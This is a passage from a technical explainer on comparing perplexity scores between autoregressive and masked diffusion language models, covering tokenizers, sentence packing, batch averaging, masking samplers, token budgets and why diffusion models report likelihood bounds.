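As in the LM1B case, a model with a larger total penalty can still have the lower perplexity if its token count is larger by a greater percentage than its penalty. The two autoregressive OpenWebText baselines, with perplexities of 16.7 and 17.54, differ by only 1.7% in nats per token, so a 2% difference in token count could have flipped their ranking. The gap between 17.54 and MDLM's bound of 22.98 is about 9% in nats per token, so it would take a much bigger difference in token count to close it.

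Baevski and Auli trained similar Transformers on LM1B with different vocabularies. To get per-word perplexity for the sub-word models, they multiplied the probabilities of each word's pieces. The two sub-word models, with a vocabulary of 32,347 entries, had perplexities of 28.29 and 28.77, while the best word-level model had 26.75. Baevski and Auli found that the sub-word models did especially poorly on rare words, because the probability of such a word is a product of several predictions.

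If Baevski and Auli had reported perplexity per token instead of per word, the sub-word models would probably have had the lowest scores. At 1.10 tokens per word, they would score 20.9 and 21.2. The better of the two would come first at any ratio above 1.017 tokens per word.

I don't know of a study that counts how often this happens across many published comparisons. The closest evidence is about switching from bits per byte to task scores. According to *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026), several research groups have trained models with the same recipe but different tokenizers. Bits per byte separated the tokenizers more consistently than task scores did, and the two measures sometimes ranked them differently.

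The number of tokens isn't a reliable guide to quality either. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* cites a 2021 comparison in which models whose tokenizers used fewer tokens per word scored higher on tasks, but also later work in which the relationship was unreliable or changed direction with the kind of task. Cutting text into many small pieces automatically lowers per-token perplexity, whether or not it helps the model do anything else.

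## How do sentence packing and batch size change the score?

Packing can change a masked diffusion model's perplexity by more than most improvements that papers report, while barely changing an autoregressive model's. On LM1B, MDLM scores 27.04 when each sentence has its own padded window and 31.78 when researchers pack sentences end to end. Batch size matters less as long as the evaluation code averages correctly, but it can affect which tokens count, how noisy a diffusion score is and how much text a model trains on.

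### Two ways to prepare LM1B

LM1B contains roughly a billion tokens of news text in shuffled sentence order. Pynadath, Shi and Zhang (2026), in *Generative Frontiers*, point out that the text therefore has no coherence across sentence boundaries. Its creators shuffled the sentences on purpose, because in 2013 they mainly wanted to know whether neural models could predict single sentences better than n-gram models, which rely on counts of short word sequences.

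Diffusion researchers usually train on LM1B with a window of 128 tokens and BERT's uncased tokenizer. The training set has about 30 million sentences and 0.9 billion tokens, so an average sentence has about 30 tokens and fills less than a quarter of the window.

Sahoo, Gokaslan and colleagues (2024), who introduced MDLM in *Simple and Effective Masked Diffusion Language Models*, give each sentence its own 128-token window, padding shorter sentences and truncating longer ones. Arriola and colleagues join the sentences and cut the result into 128-token windows. Each of these windows holds four or five sentences, and the first and last are usually incomplete.

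Arriola and colleagues packed the text because they reasoned that, if most examples hold only one sentence, training their block diffusion models with blocks longer than four tokens wouldn't be useful. They then retrained the autoregressive model, SEDD and MDLM on packed text, because they couldn't compare their results with scores from padded text.

| Model | Padded (Sahoo and colleagues) | Packed (Arriola and colleagues) | Change in nats per token |
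|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 22.32 | 22.83 | +0.02 |
| SEDD | ≤ 32.79 | ≤ 32.68 | 0.00 |
| MDLM | ≤ 27.04 | ≤ 31.78 | +0.16 |

Switching from padded to packed text changes the three models' scores by different amounts, so the gaps between them depend on how the text is prepared. MDLM is 0.19 nats per token behind the autoregressive model on padded text and 0.33 behind on packed text, while its lead over SEDD shrinks from 0.19 nats to 0.03. Comparing a packed score with a padded one can give the wrong ranking. Block diffusion with blocks of 4 tokens has a perplexity of 28.23 on packed text, which looks worse than MDLM's 27.04 on padded text, but it is 0.12 nats per token better than MDLM when both are scored on packed text.

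Sahoo and colleagues didn't train SEDD on LM1B. They took the 32.79 listed as its padded score from SEDD's developers, who may have prepared the sentences differently. If the developers packed them, both SEDD scores in the table are for packed text, which would explain why they are almost identical.

The padded autoregressive model also had less training. Sahoo and colleagues trained it for 500,000 updates, half as many as MDLM, whereas Arriola and colleagues' token count implies a million updates for every model. Sahoo and colleagues also trained an autoregressive model for 5 million updates and got a perplexity of 20.86. Interpolating on a logarithmic scale between their scores at 500,000 and 5 million updates gives about 21.9 at a million. The autoregressive model's change would then be 0.04 nats, still only about a quarter of MDLM's.

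### How much do scores vary between replications?

In *Partition Generative Modeling*, Deschenaux, Tran and Gulcehre (2025) retrained MDLM as a baseline for a new model. They followed Sahoo and colleagues' settings closely, with a million updates, 512 windows per batch and padded sentences on LM1B.

| Corpus | Original MDLM | Replication | Difference in nats per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM1B, padded | 27.04 | 27.67 | 0.023 |
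| OpenWebText, packed | 23.21 | 23.07 | 0.006 |

The replication isn't exact. For example, Deschenaux and colleagues used the Adam optimiser without weight decay, while Sahoo and colleagues used AdamW. The papers also report different network sizes, 170 million and 110 million parameters, but probably describe the same network. A Hugging Face user called Waspr trained an MDLM with Sahoo and colleagues' code and published it as *mdlm-lm1b-gpt2-packed*. It has the same 12 layers and hidden size of 768, and Waspr counts 169.6 million parameters. This also makes network size a less likely explanation for the difference between the two autoregressive baselines on OpenWebText, 17.54 and 16.7.

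Two replications are too few to estimate the spread reliably, but they give a rough sense of its size. The autoregressive model's change of 0.02 nats from padded to packed text is about as large as the difference between two attempts at the same MDLM run, so it could be noise. MDLM's change of 0.16 nats is seven times as large.

On OpenWebText, where everyone uses packing, the four MDLM scores lie within 0.01 nats of each other. They include a perplexity of 23.05, which Sahoo and colleagues report for a version whose network doesn't receive the masking rate as an input, and one of 22.98, which Arriola and colleagues list.

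### Why would packing hurt masked diffusion more?

None of these papers tests the possible causes separately, but the published numbers rule out some of them.

The packed MDLM had a higher perplexity even though it trained on more than four times as many real tokens, so a shortage of training text is not the cause. A million updates with 512 windows of 128 tokens make 65.5 billion positions. On packed text, all of these positions hold real tokens, and the model passes through the corpus 73 times. On padded text, only about 23% do, or 15 billion, which is about 17 passes.

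This makes the difference harder to explain, because more training normally helps. Sahoo and colleagues lowered the padded MDLM's perplexity from 27.04 to 23.00 by training for ten times as many updates. By interpolation, a padded MDLM trained on 65 billion real tokens would score about 24.4, and the packed model is about 0.26 nats worse than that. The packed autoregressive model is about 0.09 nats worse in a similar comparison, since the padded version reached 20.86 after training on roughly 75 billion real tokens.

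The average must leave out padding, which would make the padded scores far too low if it were counted as correctly predicted tokens. The padded autoregressive model averages 3.11 nats per scored token. If 77% of those tokens were padding with zero loss, the real tokens would have to average 13.5 nats each, which is worse than the 10.3 nats from a uniform guess over BERT's 30,522 vocabulary entries.

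BERT's tokenizer normally adds a start marker before each sentence and an end marker after it. Both are easy to predict, because the start marker is always in the same place and the end marker usually follows a full stop. With about 30 tokens per sentence, even one easily predicted token lowers the perplexity considerably. If the padded autoregressive score includes an end marker for each sentence, leaving it out would raise the perplexity from 22.32 to about 24.8.

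An autoregressive model reads the start marker as context and doesn't have to predict it. A masked diffusion model can hide any position, including the start marker, so its score may include a token that adds almost no loss. Leaving this token out of MDLM's average would raise the loss by 0.11 nats and the perplexity from 27.04 to about 30.3. Arriola and colleagues don't specify which markers they used in packed LM1B, so it isn't clear how much of this advantage their models kept.

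Padding can reveal a sentence's length to a diffusion model. Suppose a window has 30 real tokens followed by 98 padding tokens, and the evaluator hides half of all positions. About 49 padding tokens remain visible, so the model can infer almost exactly where the sentence ends. The training algorithm printed in Sahoo and colleagues' paper has no step that hides the padding from the network. An autoregressive model can't use this information, because the padding comes after the words it has to predict.

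This wouldn't matter if the score included the model's loss on padding, because that loss would account for what the padding reveals about sentence length. But the average leaves padding out, so part of the length information isn't counted. If sentences were equally likely to have any of 60 lengths, specifying the length would take ln 60, or 4.1 nats. Spread over 30 tokens, that is 0.14 nats per token. This is an upper limit on the effect, because the loss on real words already includes part of the length information. On packed text, the loss includes all of it, since no padding marks the end of a sentence.

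When unrelated sentences are packed into one window, the neighbouring sentences may help the model a little with the current sentence's style, but not with its subject. The model also has to work out where one sentence stops and the next begins. This is easy for an autoregressive model, which has already read everything up to the current word, but harder for a diffusion model when most of the window is hidden. On padded text, the sentence always starts at the first position.

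Packing also splits sentences at window edges, which affects both kinds of model. If each split adds 5 nats because the words after it have lost their context, the average rises by 5/128, or about 0.04 nats per token.

Waspr's run gives some independent evidence that packing leads to high scores. The model trained on packed LM1B with GPT-2's tokenizer and an end token after each sentence. After 500,000 updates, its validation perplexity was about 34.4 and still falling slowly. This score isn't directly comparable with Arriola and colleagues' 31.78, because GPT-2's tokenizer keeps capital letters, which the model then has to predict. But one pass takes 894 million tokens, almost the same as with BERT's tokenizer, so the number of tokens can't explain why the score is in the thirties. Waspr guesses that the score corresponds to about 27 on padded BERT tokens, but did not measure this.

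Markers and free length information could together account for most of MDLM's disadvantage on packed text. An evaluator could check this without training a new model by adding up a padded MDLM's losses on all 128 positions, including the padding, and dividing by the number of real tokens, excluding the markers. If the perplexity rose from 27 to about 30 or more, much of the difference would come from how evaluators count rather than from how well the model predicts the words.

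### How should losses be averaged over batches?

Evaluators process text in batches because it doesn't all fit in memory at once. The correct method is to add up the losses of all scored tokens, divide by the number of those tokens, and exponentiate once at the end. Two common shortcuts give different results. Suppose that one batch has 100 tokens with an average loss of 2.0 nats, and another has 900 tokens with an average of 4.0:

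| Method | Calculation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss divided by total tokens | exp(3,800 / 1,000) | 44.7 |
| Exponential of the mean batch loss | exp((2.0 + 4.0) / 2) | 20.1 |
| Mean of the batch perplexities | (7.4 + 54.6) / 2 | 31.0 |

The exponential of the mean batch loss is wrong here because it weights the small batch as much as the large one. It is correct when every batch has the same number of scored tokens, as with packed windows of equal length.

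The mean of the batch perplexities is too high even when the batches are the same size. Perplexity rises exponentially with loss, so a batch with an above-average loss raises the mean by more than a batch equally far below average lowers it. The error grows with the variation in loss between batches, which is smaller for larger batches. Suppose the true perplexity is 17.54 and the average loss varies between windows with a standard deviation of 0.4 nats. The mean of the batch perplexities would be about 19.0 with one window per batch, 17.6 with 16 windows, and 17.54 with 512, so the same model would appear to improve as the batch size increased.

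Padded text makes the first shortcut risky too, because sentences differ in length. For example, a 10-token sentence with an average loss of 4.5 nats and a 50-token sentence with an average of 3.5 have a combined perplexity of 39.1. If each sentence is its own batch, the exponential of the mean batch loss is 54.6 instead. With 512 sentences per batch, the batches' token counts differ by only a few percent and the error almost disappears. Scoring an autoregressive model twice with different batch sizes is a simple test for such mistakes, because correct code gives the same perplexity both times, apart from rounding.

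These shortcuts still appear in new papers, sometimes harmlessly. *Attention, Dynamic Wave and Hybrid Sequence Mixers in Language Models* (Babarytskyi and Babarytskyi, 2026) compares three small models on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories, and defines perplexity as the exponential of the mean batch loss. The test set has 2,000 windows of 512 tokens in 63 batches, which means 32 windows in every batch except the last, which has 16. Each window in the last batch therefore counts twice as much as one in any other batch. But even if the windows in the last batch had losses 0.5 nats above the rest, the perplexity would be only 0.4% too high.

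Their quick estimate, based on the first 50 batches, has a larger error. It gives the Transformer a perplexity of 6.75, compared with 6.93 on the full test set. The other two models also score about 3% lower on the first 50 batches, so the ranking stays the same. But comparing one model's quick score with another's full score would introduce an error about as large as the difference between the two MDLM replications on LM1B.

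### What happens to leftover tokens?

Packing rarely comes out even, so the evaluator has to do something with the tokens that don't fill a last window. A common recipe makes this happen many times. It processes documents in groups, often 1,000 at a time, joins the tokens of each group, cuts them into windows and throws away what is left at the end of the group. On average, each group loses about half a window. For LM1B, with about 30 tokens per sentence, the losses are roughly:

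| Sentences per group | Lost with 128-token windows | Lost with 1,024-token windows |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21% | All of them |
| 100 | 2% | 17% |
| 1,000 | 0.2% | 1.7% |

With ten sentences per group and the longer window, a group has only about 300 tokens and never fills a window.

Losing tokens from shuffled sentences mostly makes the score less precise, because the lost tokens are a random sample. With longer documents, the loss always falls on the end of the last document in a group, which could introduce a small bias. The group size also determines where the windows start, so two evaluators using the same corpus can score slightly different text. Arriola and colleagues describe how they join and cut the text but don't mention leftover tokens.

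Batching the finished windows can lose text again. Training code often drops the last batch if it is incomplete, which does no harm because the code reshuffles the data for the next pass. In evaluation, dropping that batch removes part of the test set. With 2,000 windows, it would remove 16 at a batch size of 32, but 464 at a batch size of 512, or 23% of the test set. Babarytskyi and Babarytskyi correctly drop incomplete batches in training but keep them in evaluation.

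### Why does batch size affect the noise in a diffusion score?

To score a masked diffusion model, an evaluator picks a masking rate for each window, hides that share of the tokens at random, and measures how well the model restores them. The loss rises with the share of tokens hidden. The score should be an average over all rates from 0 to 1, but Sahoo and colleagues test each window at only one rate. If too many windows happen to get high rates, the perplexity comes out too high.

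To reduce this noise, they use a low-discrepancy sampler, which divides the range from 0 to 1 into N equal intervals for a batch of N windows and draws one masking rate from each. A batch of four gets one rate below 0.25, one between 0.25 and 0.5, and so on. With independent draws, all four rates would be above 0.5 in 1 of 16 batches on average. Arriola and colleagues give every block in every window its own interval, so 512 windows with blocks of 4 tokens have 16,384 intervals.

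The sampler's benefit depends on the batch size. Suppose that the expected loss rises in a straight line from 1.0 nat when almost nothing is hidden to 5.6 nats when everything is, for an average of 3.3 nats and a perplexity of about 27. For a test set of 5,120 windows, the choice of masking rates would add this much noise (one standard deviation, in nats per token):

| Windows per batch | Independent rates | Low-discrepancy sampler |
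|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| 32 | 0.019 | 0.0006 |
| 512 | 0.019 | 0.00004 |

With one window per batch, the sampler has no effect, and the perplexity would vary by about ±0.5 from run to run. Larger batches reduce the noise without changing the expected score. The sampler doesn't remove the noise from which tokens the evaluator happens to hide, so real scores vary more than the last column shows.

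The order of the windows can also matter. In the version that Sahoo and colleagues describe, the first window in a batch always gets the lowest interval and the last window the highest. This does no harm when the sentences are in random order, but evaluators sometimes sort sentences by length to reduce padding. Short sentences would then always get low masking rates and long ones high rates, which could bias the score however large the test set is.

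Sahoo and colleagues scored their LM1B model with five random seeds and got a perplexity of 27.04 with a standard deviation of 0.01. The replication's score differs by 0.63, which is far more than the variation between seeds, so the difference must come from training or set-up. Sahoo and colleagues say the sampler played a key role in reducing the variance, but the comparison they cite is between versions of their loss function and has no run without the sampler. The less simplified versions had standard deviations of 0.07 or 0.15, so the simpler loss may explain some of the reduction.

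The masking schedule, which controls how quickly the masking rate rises, also affects the variance of the loss. Sahoo and colleagues scored one OpenWebText model with four schedules. The average loss was 3.30 each time, but the variance per window ranged from 1.81 to 7.57.

### Training batch size and the token budget

Batch size helps determine how much text a model gets in training, because the token budget is the number of updates times windows per batch times tokens per window. Researchers count this budget in different ways, which can make unequal budgets look equal. For a diffusion model, Sahoo and colleagues count only the hidden positions, which are half of all positions on average, so they gave the autoregressive models half as many updates as their diffusion model, MDLM. Arriola and colleagues count every position. Both counts include padding.

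Sahoo and colleagues trained at two budgets on LM1B. The last column but one is an estimate based on 23% real tokens in padded windows:

| Model | Updates | Budget as reported | All positions | Positions with real text | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive, padded | 0.5 million | 33 billion | 33 billion | 8 billion | 22.32 |
| MDLM, padded | 1 million | 33 billion | 66 billion | 15 billion | ≤ 27.04 |
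| Autoregressive, padded | 5 million | 327 billion | 328 billion | 75 billion | 20.86 |
| MDLM, padded | 10 million | 327 billion | 655 billion | 150 billion | ≤ 23.00 |
| Autoregressive, packed | 1 million | 65 billion | 66 billion | 66 billion | 22.83 |
| MDLM, packed | 1 million | 65 billion | 66 billion | 66 billion | ≤ 31.78 |

With ten times the training, MDLM's gap to the autoregressive model on padded text falls from 0.19 to 0.10 nats. The MDLM that scored 23.00 had ten times as many updates as the autoregressive model that scored 22.83, and it predicted padded rather than packed text, so their close scores don't show that the two models are almost equal.

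The same counting problem affects OpenWebText. For models trained for a million updates, Sahoo and colleagues report a budget of 262 billion tokens in one table and 524 billion in another. They trained their autoregressive model, which has a perplexity of 17.54, for 500,000 updates, or 262 billion positions. Arriola and colleagues list the same 17.54 in a table of models trained on 524 billion tokens, so the autoregressive model probably had half the training listed there. If so, the comparison slightly favours the diffusion models.

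Batch size also affects how noisy each update is. Arriola and colleagues studied this on LM1B with block diffusion models that use single-token blocks. In theory, such a model has the same loss as an autoregressive model. But after 250,000 updates, training with the usual random masking gave a perplexity of 25.56, compared with 22.88 for the autoregressive model. Only hidden tokens contribute to the loss, and random masking hides half the tokens on average, so each update relies on fewer predictions. When they hid every token the model had to predict, the perplexity fell to 22.88, matching the autoregressive model.

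They also trained an autoregressive model with a randomly varying batch size, to imitate the noise of diffusion training. Its perplexity was 24.37, which is 0.06 nats per token worse than with a fixed batch size. Training on less text is unlikely to explain the gap, because four times as much training improved their autoregressive model only from 22.88 to 22.83. The noisier updates are a more likely cause.

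Deschenaux and colleagues found that a larger batch helped MDLM much more on LM1B than on OpenWebText. They doubled the batch by making two copies of each window and hiding exactly the tokens in one copy that were visible in the other. Every token then contributes to the loss once per update, without any new text being added. Perplexity fell from 27.67 to 25.72 on LM1B and from 23.07 to 22.98 on OpenWebText.

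Padding is a likely reason for the difference. A batch of 512 windows contains about 15,000 real tokens on padded LM1B, but about 524,000 on OpenWebText. Updates on LM1B are probably much noisier to begin with, so halving the noise helps more.

According to the same paper's introduction, the new model's perplexity on LM1B is 1.95 lower than MDLM's. In the results table, however, the new model scores 26.80, only 0.87 lower. The 1.95 is the improvement from 27.67 to 25.72 that the researchers got by training an ordinary MDLM with the doubled batch.

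## Why do diffusion language models report a bound instead of an exact likelihood?

The probability that a masked diffusion model gives to a text is the average of its probabilities under every possible order of revealing the tokens, and there are far too many orders to compute it. Researchers instead estimate the average of the logarithms of those probabilities, which takes little compute. The average of the logarithms is never higher than the logarithm of the average, so the perplexity calculated from it is never lower than the model's true perplexity, apart from sampling noise.

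### One text, many orders

Take a text of two tokens, "New York". An autoregressive model always predicts "New" first and "York" second, so there is only one product to compute. A masked diffusion model has learned to fill any gap from whatever tokens are visible, and it can start with either word. Suppose its network gives these probabilities:

| Order | First token revealed | Second token revealed | Probability of the text |
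|---|---|---|---|
| "New", then "York" | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| "York", then "New" | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.02 |

If the network's predictions were consistent, both orders would give the same product, because the probability of two words occurring together doesn't depend on which one you predict first. Training doesn't enforce this consistency, because the network learns each of the four predictions as a separate fill-in-the-blank exercise and makes a different error on each.

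In the basic version of masked diffusion, the model picks at random which position to reveal next, so each order has a 50% chance. The probability that the model writes "New York" is 0.5 × 0.08 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.05. The perplexity over the two tokens is √(1/0.05), or 4.47.

Three tokens can be revealed in six orders, and L tokens in L! orders (the product of all whole numbers up to L). That is about 4 × 10^215 orders for the 128-token windows of LM1B and 5 × 10^2639 for the 1,024-token windows of OpenWebText. Turok, Schiff and colleagues (2026) point out in *DUEL* that the full count is higher, because a diffusion model may also reveal several tokens in one step. "New York" then has a third route, both words at once, and a three-token text has 13 routes instead of six. Each route needs its own series of network runs, because the visible tokens given to the network are different every time.

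### Averaging the logarithms instead

The standard workaround is to average the log probabilities of the orders instead of taking the logarithm of their average probability, which gives a bound on the true score. For "New York", the two orders have negative log probabilities of 2.526 and 3.912 nats, which average 3.219. Dividing by two tokens and exponentiating gives a perplexity of 5.00, compared with the true 4.47.

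Replacing the logarithm of an average with the average of the logarithms can lower the score but never raise it, a result known as Jensen's inequality. The logarithm curve gets flatter as probabilities rise, so a low value pulls the average down by more than an equally distant high value pulls it up. Here 0.08 and 0.02 are both 0.03 away from the true 0.05, but the logarithm of 0.08 is only 0.47 nats above that of 0.05, while the logarithm of 0.02 is 0.92 nats below it. The average of the logarithms is therefore a lower bound on the log-likelihood, called the evidence lower bound (ELBO). Perplexity uses the negative log-likelihood, so the lower bound becomes an upper bound on perplexity, here "≤ 5.00".

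The gap between the two numbers, the slack, disappears only if every order gives the text the same probability. The more the orders disagree, the larger it gets, even if the true perplexity stays the same:

| Probability in one order | Probability in the other | True perplexity | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 4.47 | 4.47 |
| 0.08 | 0.02 | 4.47 | 5.00 |
| 0.09 | 0.01 | 4.47 | 5.77 |
| 0.099 | 0.001 | 4.47 | 10.03 |

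For a perfect model, the bound would equal the exact likelihood, because the true probabilities of a language give a text the same likelihood whatever order its tokens are predicted in. For any real model, the gap between the two is unknown unless someone finds another way to compute the likelihood.

Averaging the probabilities of a few thousand random orders doesn't reliably estimate the exact likelihood of a long text, because a tiny number of exceptionally good orders dominates the true average. Suppose that the log-probability of a 1,024-token window varies from order to order along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 nats, which is small compared with a total penalty of about 3,200 nats. The logarithm of the average probability is then 50 nats (half the square of the standard deviation) higher than the average log-probability, or about 0.05 nats per token. But the orders that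 make up most of the average probability lie about ten standard deviations above the mean, and no feasible number of random draws would find one. The average log-probability is much easier to estimate because a few exceptionally good orders can't dominate it.

### From orders to a training loss

Regrouping the terms makes it possible to compute the bound without going through whole orders. The "New York" example involves four predictions. The network makes two of them with both words hidden, where the loss is 2.303 nats for "New" and 3.219 for "York", an average of 2.761. It makes the other two with the other word visible, where the loss is 0.223 for "York" and 0.693 for "New", an average of 0.458. The two averages add up to 3.219, the same total as before.

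This works for any length. For each number m from L down to 1, the evaluator hides m tokens at random and takes the average penalty on the hidden ones. The L averages add up to the bound. Researchers usually pick a masking rate t between 0 and 1 instead of a fixed number of tokens, and hide each token independently with probability t. The formula becomes

bound on the total penalty = average over t of [(1/t) × sum of the penalties on the hidden tokens]

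At rate t, the evaluator hides both words of "New York" with probability t² and each word alone with probability t(1 − t). Dividing the expected penalty by t gives 5.521t + 0.916(1 − t), where 5.521 is the sum of the two words' penalties when both are hidden and 0.916 is the sum of their penalties when each is hidden alone. The average over all t is again 3.219.

Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues (2026) note in *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* that the sum of penalties is the loss used to train BERT, and that the factor 1/t corrects for the share of tokens hidden. BERT-style training usually hides a fixed 15% of the tokens, but the bound covers every masking rate.

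The formula can also score a BERT-style model that was never trained to generate text, because such a model also predicts masked words. Sahoo and colleagues found that their BERT-style model had a perplexity of at most 78 on C4, a web corpus. Further training on the diffusion loss, for less than 1% as long as the original training, lowered this bound to 35. An autoregressive model had a perplexity of 22. The initial bound was probably high because the formula includes predictions on heavily masked texts, which ordinary BERT training never includes.

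The weight has to match how the evaluator picks masking rates. If the schedule favours high rates, each text masked at a high rate must count for less. When the weights match, the choice of schedule doesn't change the expected bound, which is why the four schedules that Sahoo and colleagues compared gave the same average loss.

Other weights may train a better model, but then the loss is no longer a bound. The formula above gives a very large weight to a nearly complete text with one hidden word, which makes training noisy. In *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Sahoo, Lemercier and colleagues (2026) therefore train with a constant weight of 1 and return to the proper weights for evaluation. The "New York" example shows why evaluation needs the proper weights. With a constant weight, the expected loss is 1.993 nats. Dividing it by the two tokens would give a "perplexity" of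 2.71, well below the true 4.47, while dividing it by the expected number of hidden tokens, which is one, would give 7.34. A training loss reported for a diffusion model may therefore not convert to a perplexity.

### A noisy estimate of the bound

Sahoo et al. and Arriola et al. use a Monte Carlo estimate of the average over every masking rate and every choice of hidden tokens, which no evaluator computes in full. They draw one masking rate per window or block and rely on the size of the test set to average out the noise.

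The estimate for a two-token text varies widely between draws. At a masking rate of 0.1, the evaluator hides neither token 81% of the time and records a penalty of zero. It hides both tokens 1% of the time and records 55 nats. The expected value at this rate is 1.38 nats. Estimates for windows of 1,024 tokens are much less noisy because the share of hidden tokens is always close to the chosen rate, and the low-discrepancy sampler reduces the noise further.

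Sampling noise can move the estimated bound up or down, so the "≤" sign is guaranteed only for the expected value. If the gap between the bound and the model's true perplexity is very small, or the test set is short, an unlucky draw can put the reported bound below the true perplexity.

### How does the number of diffusion steps change the bound?

The formula above is for a model that reveals its tokens one at a time. In practice, people use diffusion models because they can reveal many tokens at once, and the bound for that kind of generation is higher. Sahoo and colleagues scored one MDLM, trained on OpenWebText, with different numbers of steps:

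| Steps | Tokens revealed per step, on average | Perplexity bound | Nats per token above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 102 | 42.18 | 0.604 |
| 20 | 51 | 30.70 | 0.287 |
| 50 | 20 | 25.77 | 0.112 |
| 100 | 10 | 24.35 | 0.055 |
| 200 | 5 | 23.66 | 0.026 |
| 500 | 2 | 23.26 | 0.009 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 23.15 | 0.004 |
| No limit | One at a time | 23.05 | 0 |

The network is the same in every row. The excess over the last row roughly halves whenever the number of steps doubles.

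The model predicts tokens revealed in the same step independently of each other. If it reveals both words of "New York" at once, the probability is 0.10 × 0.04 = 0.004 and the perplexity is 15.8, compared with a probability of 0.08 or 0.02 when the second word can depend on the first. Kuleshov and colleagues give the example of "she sell", which can result from guessing each word separately when either "she sells" or "they sell" would be fine.

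Generating in ten steps produces a different mixture of texts from generating in a thousand, so the 42.18 is a bound on a different quantity, and much of the rise is probably a real loss of quality. With an unlimited number of steps, two tokens almost never appear in the same step, so the 23.05 is for a model that reveals one token at a time. That model has to run the network about 1,024 times per window, as often as an autoregressive model. The bounds in most tables are for this slow kind of generation and don't measure how much worse the model gets when it generates quickly.

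The step count matters less in training. On LM1B, Sahoo and colleagues got a bound of 27.19 from an MDLM trained with 1,000 discrete steps and 27.04 from one trained on the continuous formula. Their model always copies the tokens that are already visible, and removing that rule had a larger effect. It raised the 1,000-step model's bound to 28.56, because the network then has to learn to copy and can get it wrong.

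### Why does slack differ between kinds of diffusion?

Pynadath and colleagues use a standard identity to explain the slack:

log-likelihood = bound + KL(q‖p)

Here a "path" is the sequence of steps by which the model produces the finished text, which in masked diffusion means the order in which it reveals the tokens. The distribution q gives the weight of each path in the evaluator's average. The distribution p gives the probability that the model took each path, given that it produced this text. For "New York", q gives each order a probability of 0.5. The text is four times as likely under the first order as under the second, so p gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.223 nats, exactly the difference between the bound of 3.219 and the true penalty of 2.996.

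The slack in the bound therefore depends on what a path is and how the evaluator samples paths, both of which vary between kinds of diffusion. Since nobody can normally compute the divergence, Pynadath and colleagues consider direct comparisons between models with different path structures unreliable.

**Uniform-state diffusion** replaces tokens with random words from the vocabulary instead of a mask symbol. The model can't see which tokens are noise, and it may change the same position several times, so a path is a sequence of intermediate texts, not just an order of positions. Sahoo, Lemercier and colleagues write the bound with a penalty at every position, including those that still hold the original token, whereas the masked bound has penalties only for hidden tokens.

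In *Efficient Perplexity Bound and Ratio Matching in Discrete Diffusion Language Models*, Haxholli, Gurbuz and colleagues (2025) combined random token changes with masking. In this process, which they call roulette diffusion, a token can change into random other tokens until a mask replaces it for good. They also derived a second formula that bounds the perplexity of such models. It needs less computation than the one that came with SEDD, and it gave slightly lower values in their experiments. A single model can therefore have two valid published bounds. They also show that a related bound, on the divergence between model and data, becomes exact if the network's estimates match the probabilities that the model produces at every stage of generation. A perfect network would meet this condition, but there is no guarantee of how close an imperfect one comes.

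Two different formulas can also give the same bound. SEDD's network estimates ratios of probabilities, while MDLM's predicts the hidden tokens directly. Sahoo and colleagues proved that with masking noise, SEDD's bound equals MDLM's when the ratios are written in terms of MDLM's predictions. Comparing SEDD with MDLM on OpenWebText is therefore safer than comparing a masked model with a uniform-state model.

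**Latent diffusion** moves the noise out of the text altogether. Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Latent Diffusion Language Model*, train an encoder that turns text into continuous vectors, a diffusion model that generates such vectors, and a decoder that turns them back into text. The probability of a text is an integral over all possible vectors. The bound replaces this with an average over the vectors that the encoder proposes for that text:

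bound = average of [log P(text | vectors) + log P(vectors) − log Q(vectors | text)]

The encoder's distribution Q isn't part of the model's definition of P(text), so a different encoder could change the reported perplexity without changing the probability of any text. Computing P(vectors) also requires solving a differential equation numerically with a randomised estimate of one term, which adds noise that masked diffusion doesn't have.

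Guo and colleagues also describe a tighter estimate, IWAE, named after the importance-weighted autoencoder. It draws K samples and averages their probability weights before taking the logarithm. The same idea works for orders. If an evaluator averages the probabilities of "New York" under two random orders before taking the logarithm, the expected bound falls from 5.00 to 4.73. With more draws it approaches 4.47, but very slowly for long texts because good orders are rare. A perplexity from a latent model therefore means little without the type of estimate and the value of K.

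Guo and colleagues score an answer given a question by estimating the log-probability of the question and answer together, then subtracting the estimate for the question alone. Each estimate is a lower bound that may be too low by an unknown amount, so the difference can be too high or too low and isn't a bound.

Some diffusion models have no usable likelihood. One example is SSD-LM, which adds continuous noise to text one block at a time. Arriola and colleagues could compare their models with it only on output quality.

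### Why a block of one token gives the exact score

Like masked diffusion, block diffusion can reveal tokens in different orders, but the order varies only within each block. The bound is the sum of the blocks' separate bounds, each computed with the earlier blocks fully visible. A block of four tokens can be revealed one token at a time in 24 orders. A block of one token has only one order, so differences between orders cannot loosen the bound.

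When a block contains a single token, the evaluator hides that token with probability t. The penalty is multiplied by 1/t if the token is hidden and is zero if it is visible. On average, the factor 1/t cancels the probability t, leaving the ordinary penalty for predicting the token from all the tokens before it. The result is therefore the autoregressive score at any masking rate.

A diffusion model can have a high perplexity because its network predicts poorly or because its bound is loose. Single-token blocks help separate these two reasons because their bound has no slack. Arriola and colleagues' first diffusion model with single-token blocks did worse on LM1B than their autoregressive model. They printed its score with a "≤" sign, but the whole difference came from the networks, which is why changing the masking in training could remove it.

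On OpenWebText, the perplexity bound rises from 20.73 for blocks of 4 tokens to 21.68 for blocks of 8 and 22.27 for blocks of 16. MDLM, which treats the whole window as one block, has a bound of 22.98. The rise may come partly from a looser bound and partly from worse predictions.

For an arbitrary network, the bound can fall as the block size grows, although Arriola and colleagues state as a general result that it can only rise. If the probabilities in the "New York" example were swapped, with 0.02 for left to right and 0.08 for right to left, blocks of one token would force the left-to-right order and give a perplexity of 7.07, while a block of two would give the same bound as before, 5.00. For any network, slack is impossible with one token per block and possible with more. Whether the bound rises in practice depends on the network, and in Arriola and colleagues' experiments it did.

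### What follows from a bound?

The table gives the conclusions for two models that have scored the same tokens in the same way:

| Printed scores | What follows about the true perplexities |
|---|---|
| Two exact scores | The lower score is the better one |
| A bound below an exact score | The diffusion model's perplexity is lower |
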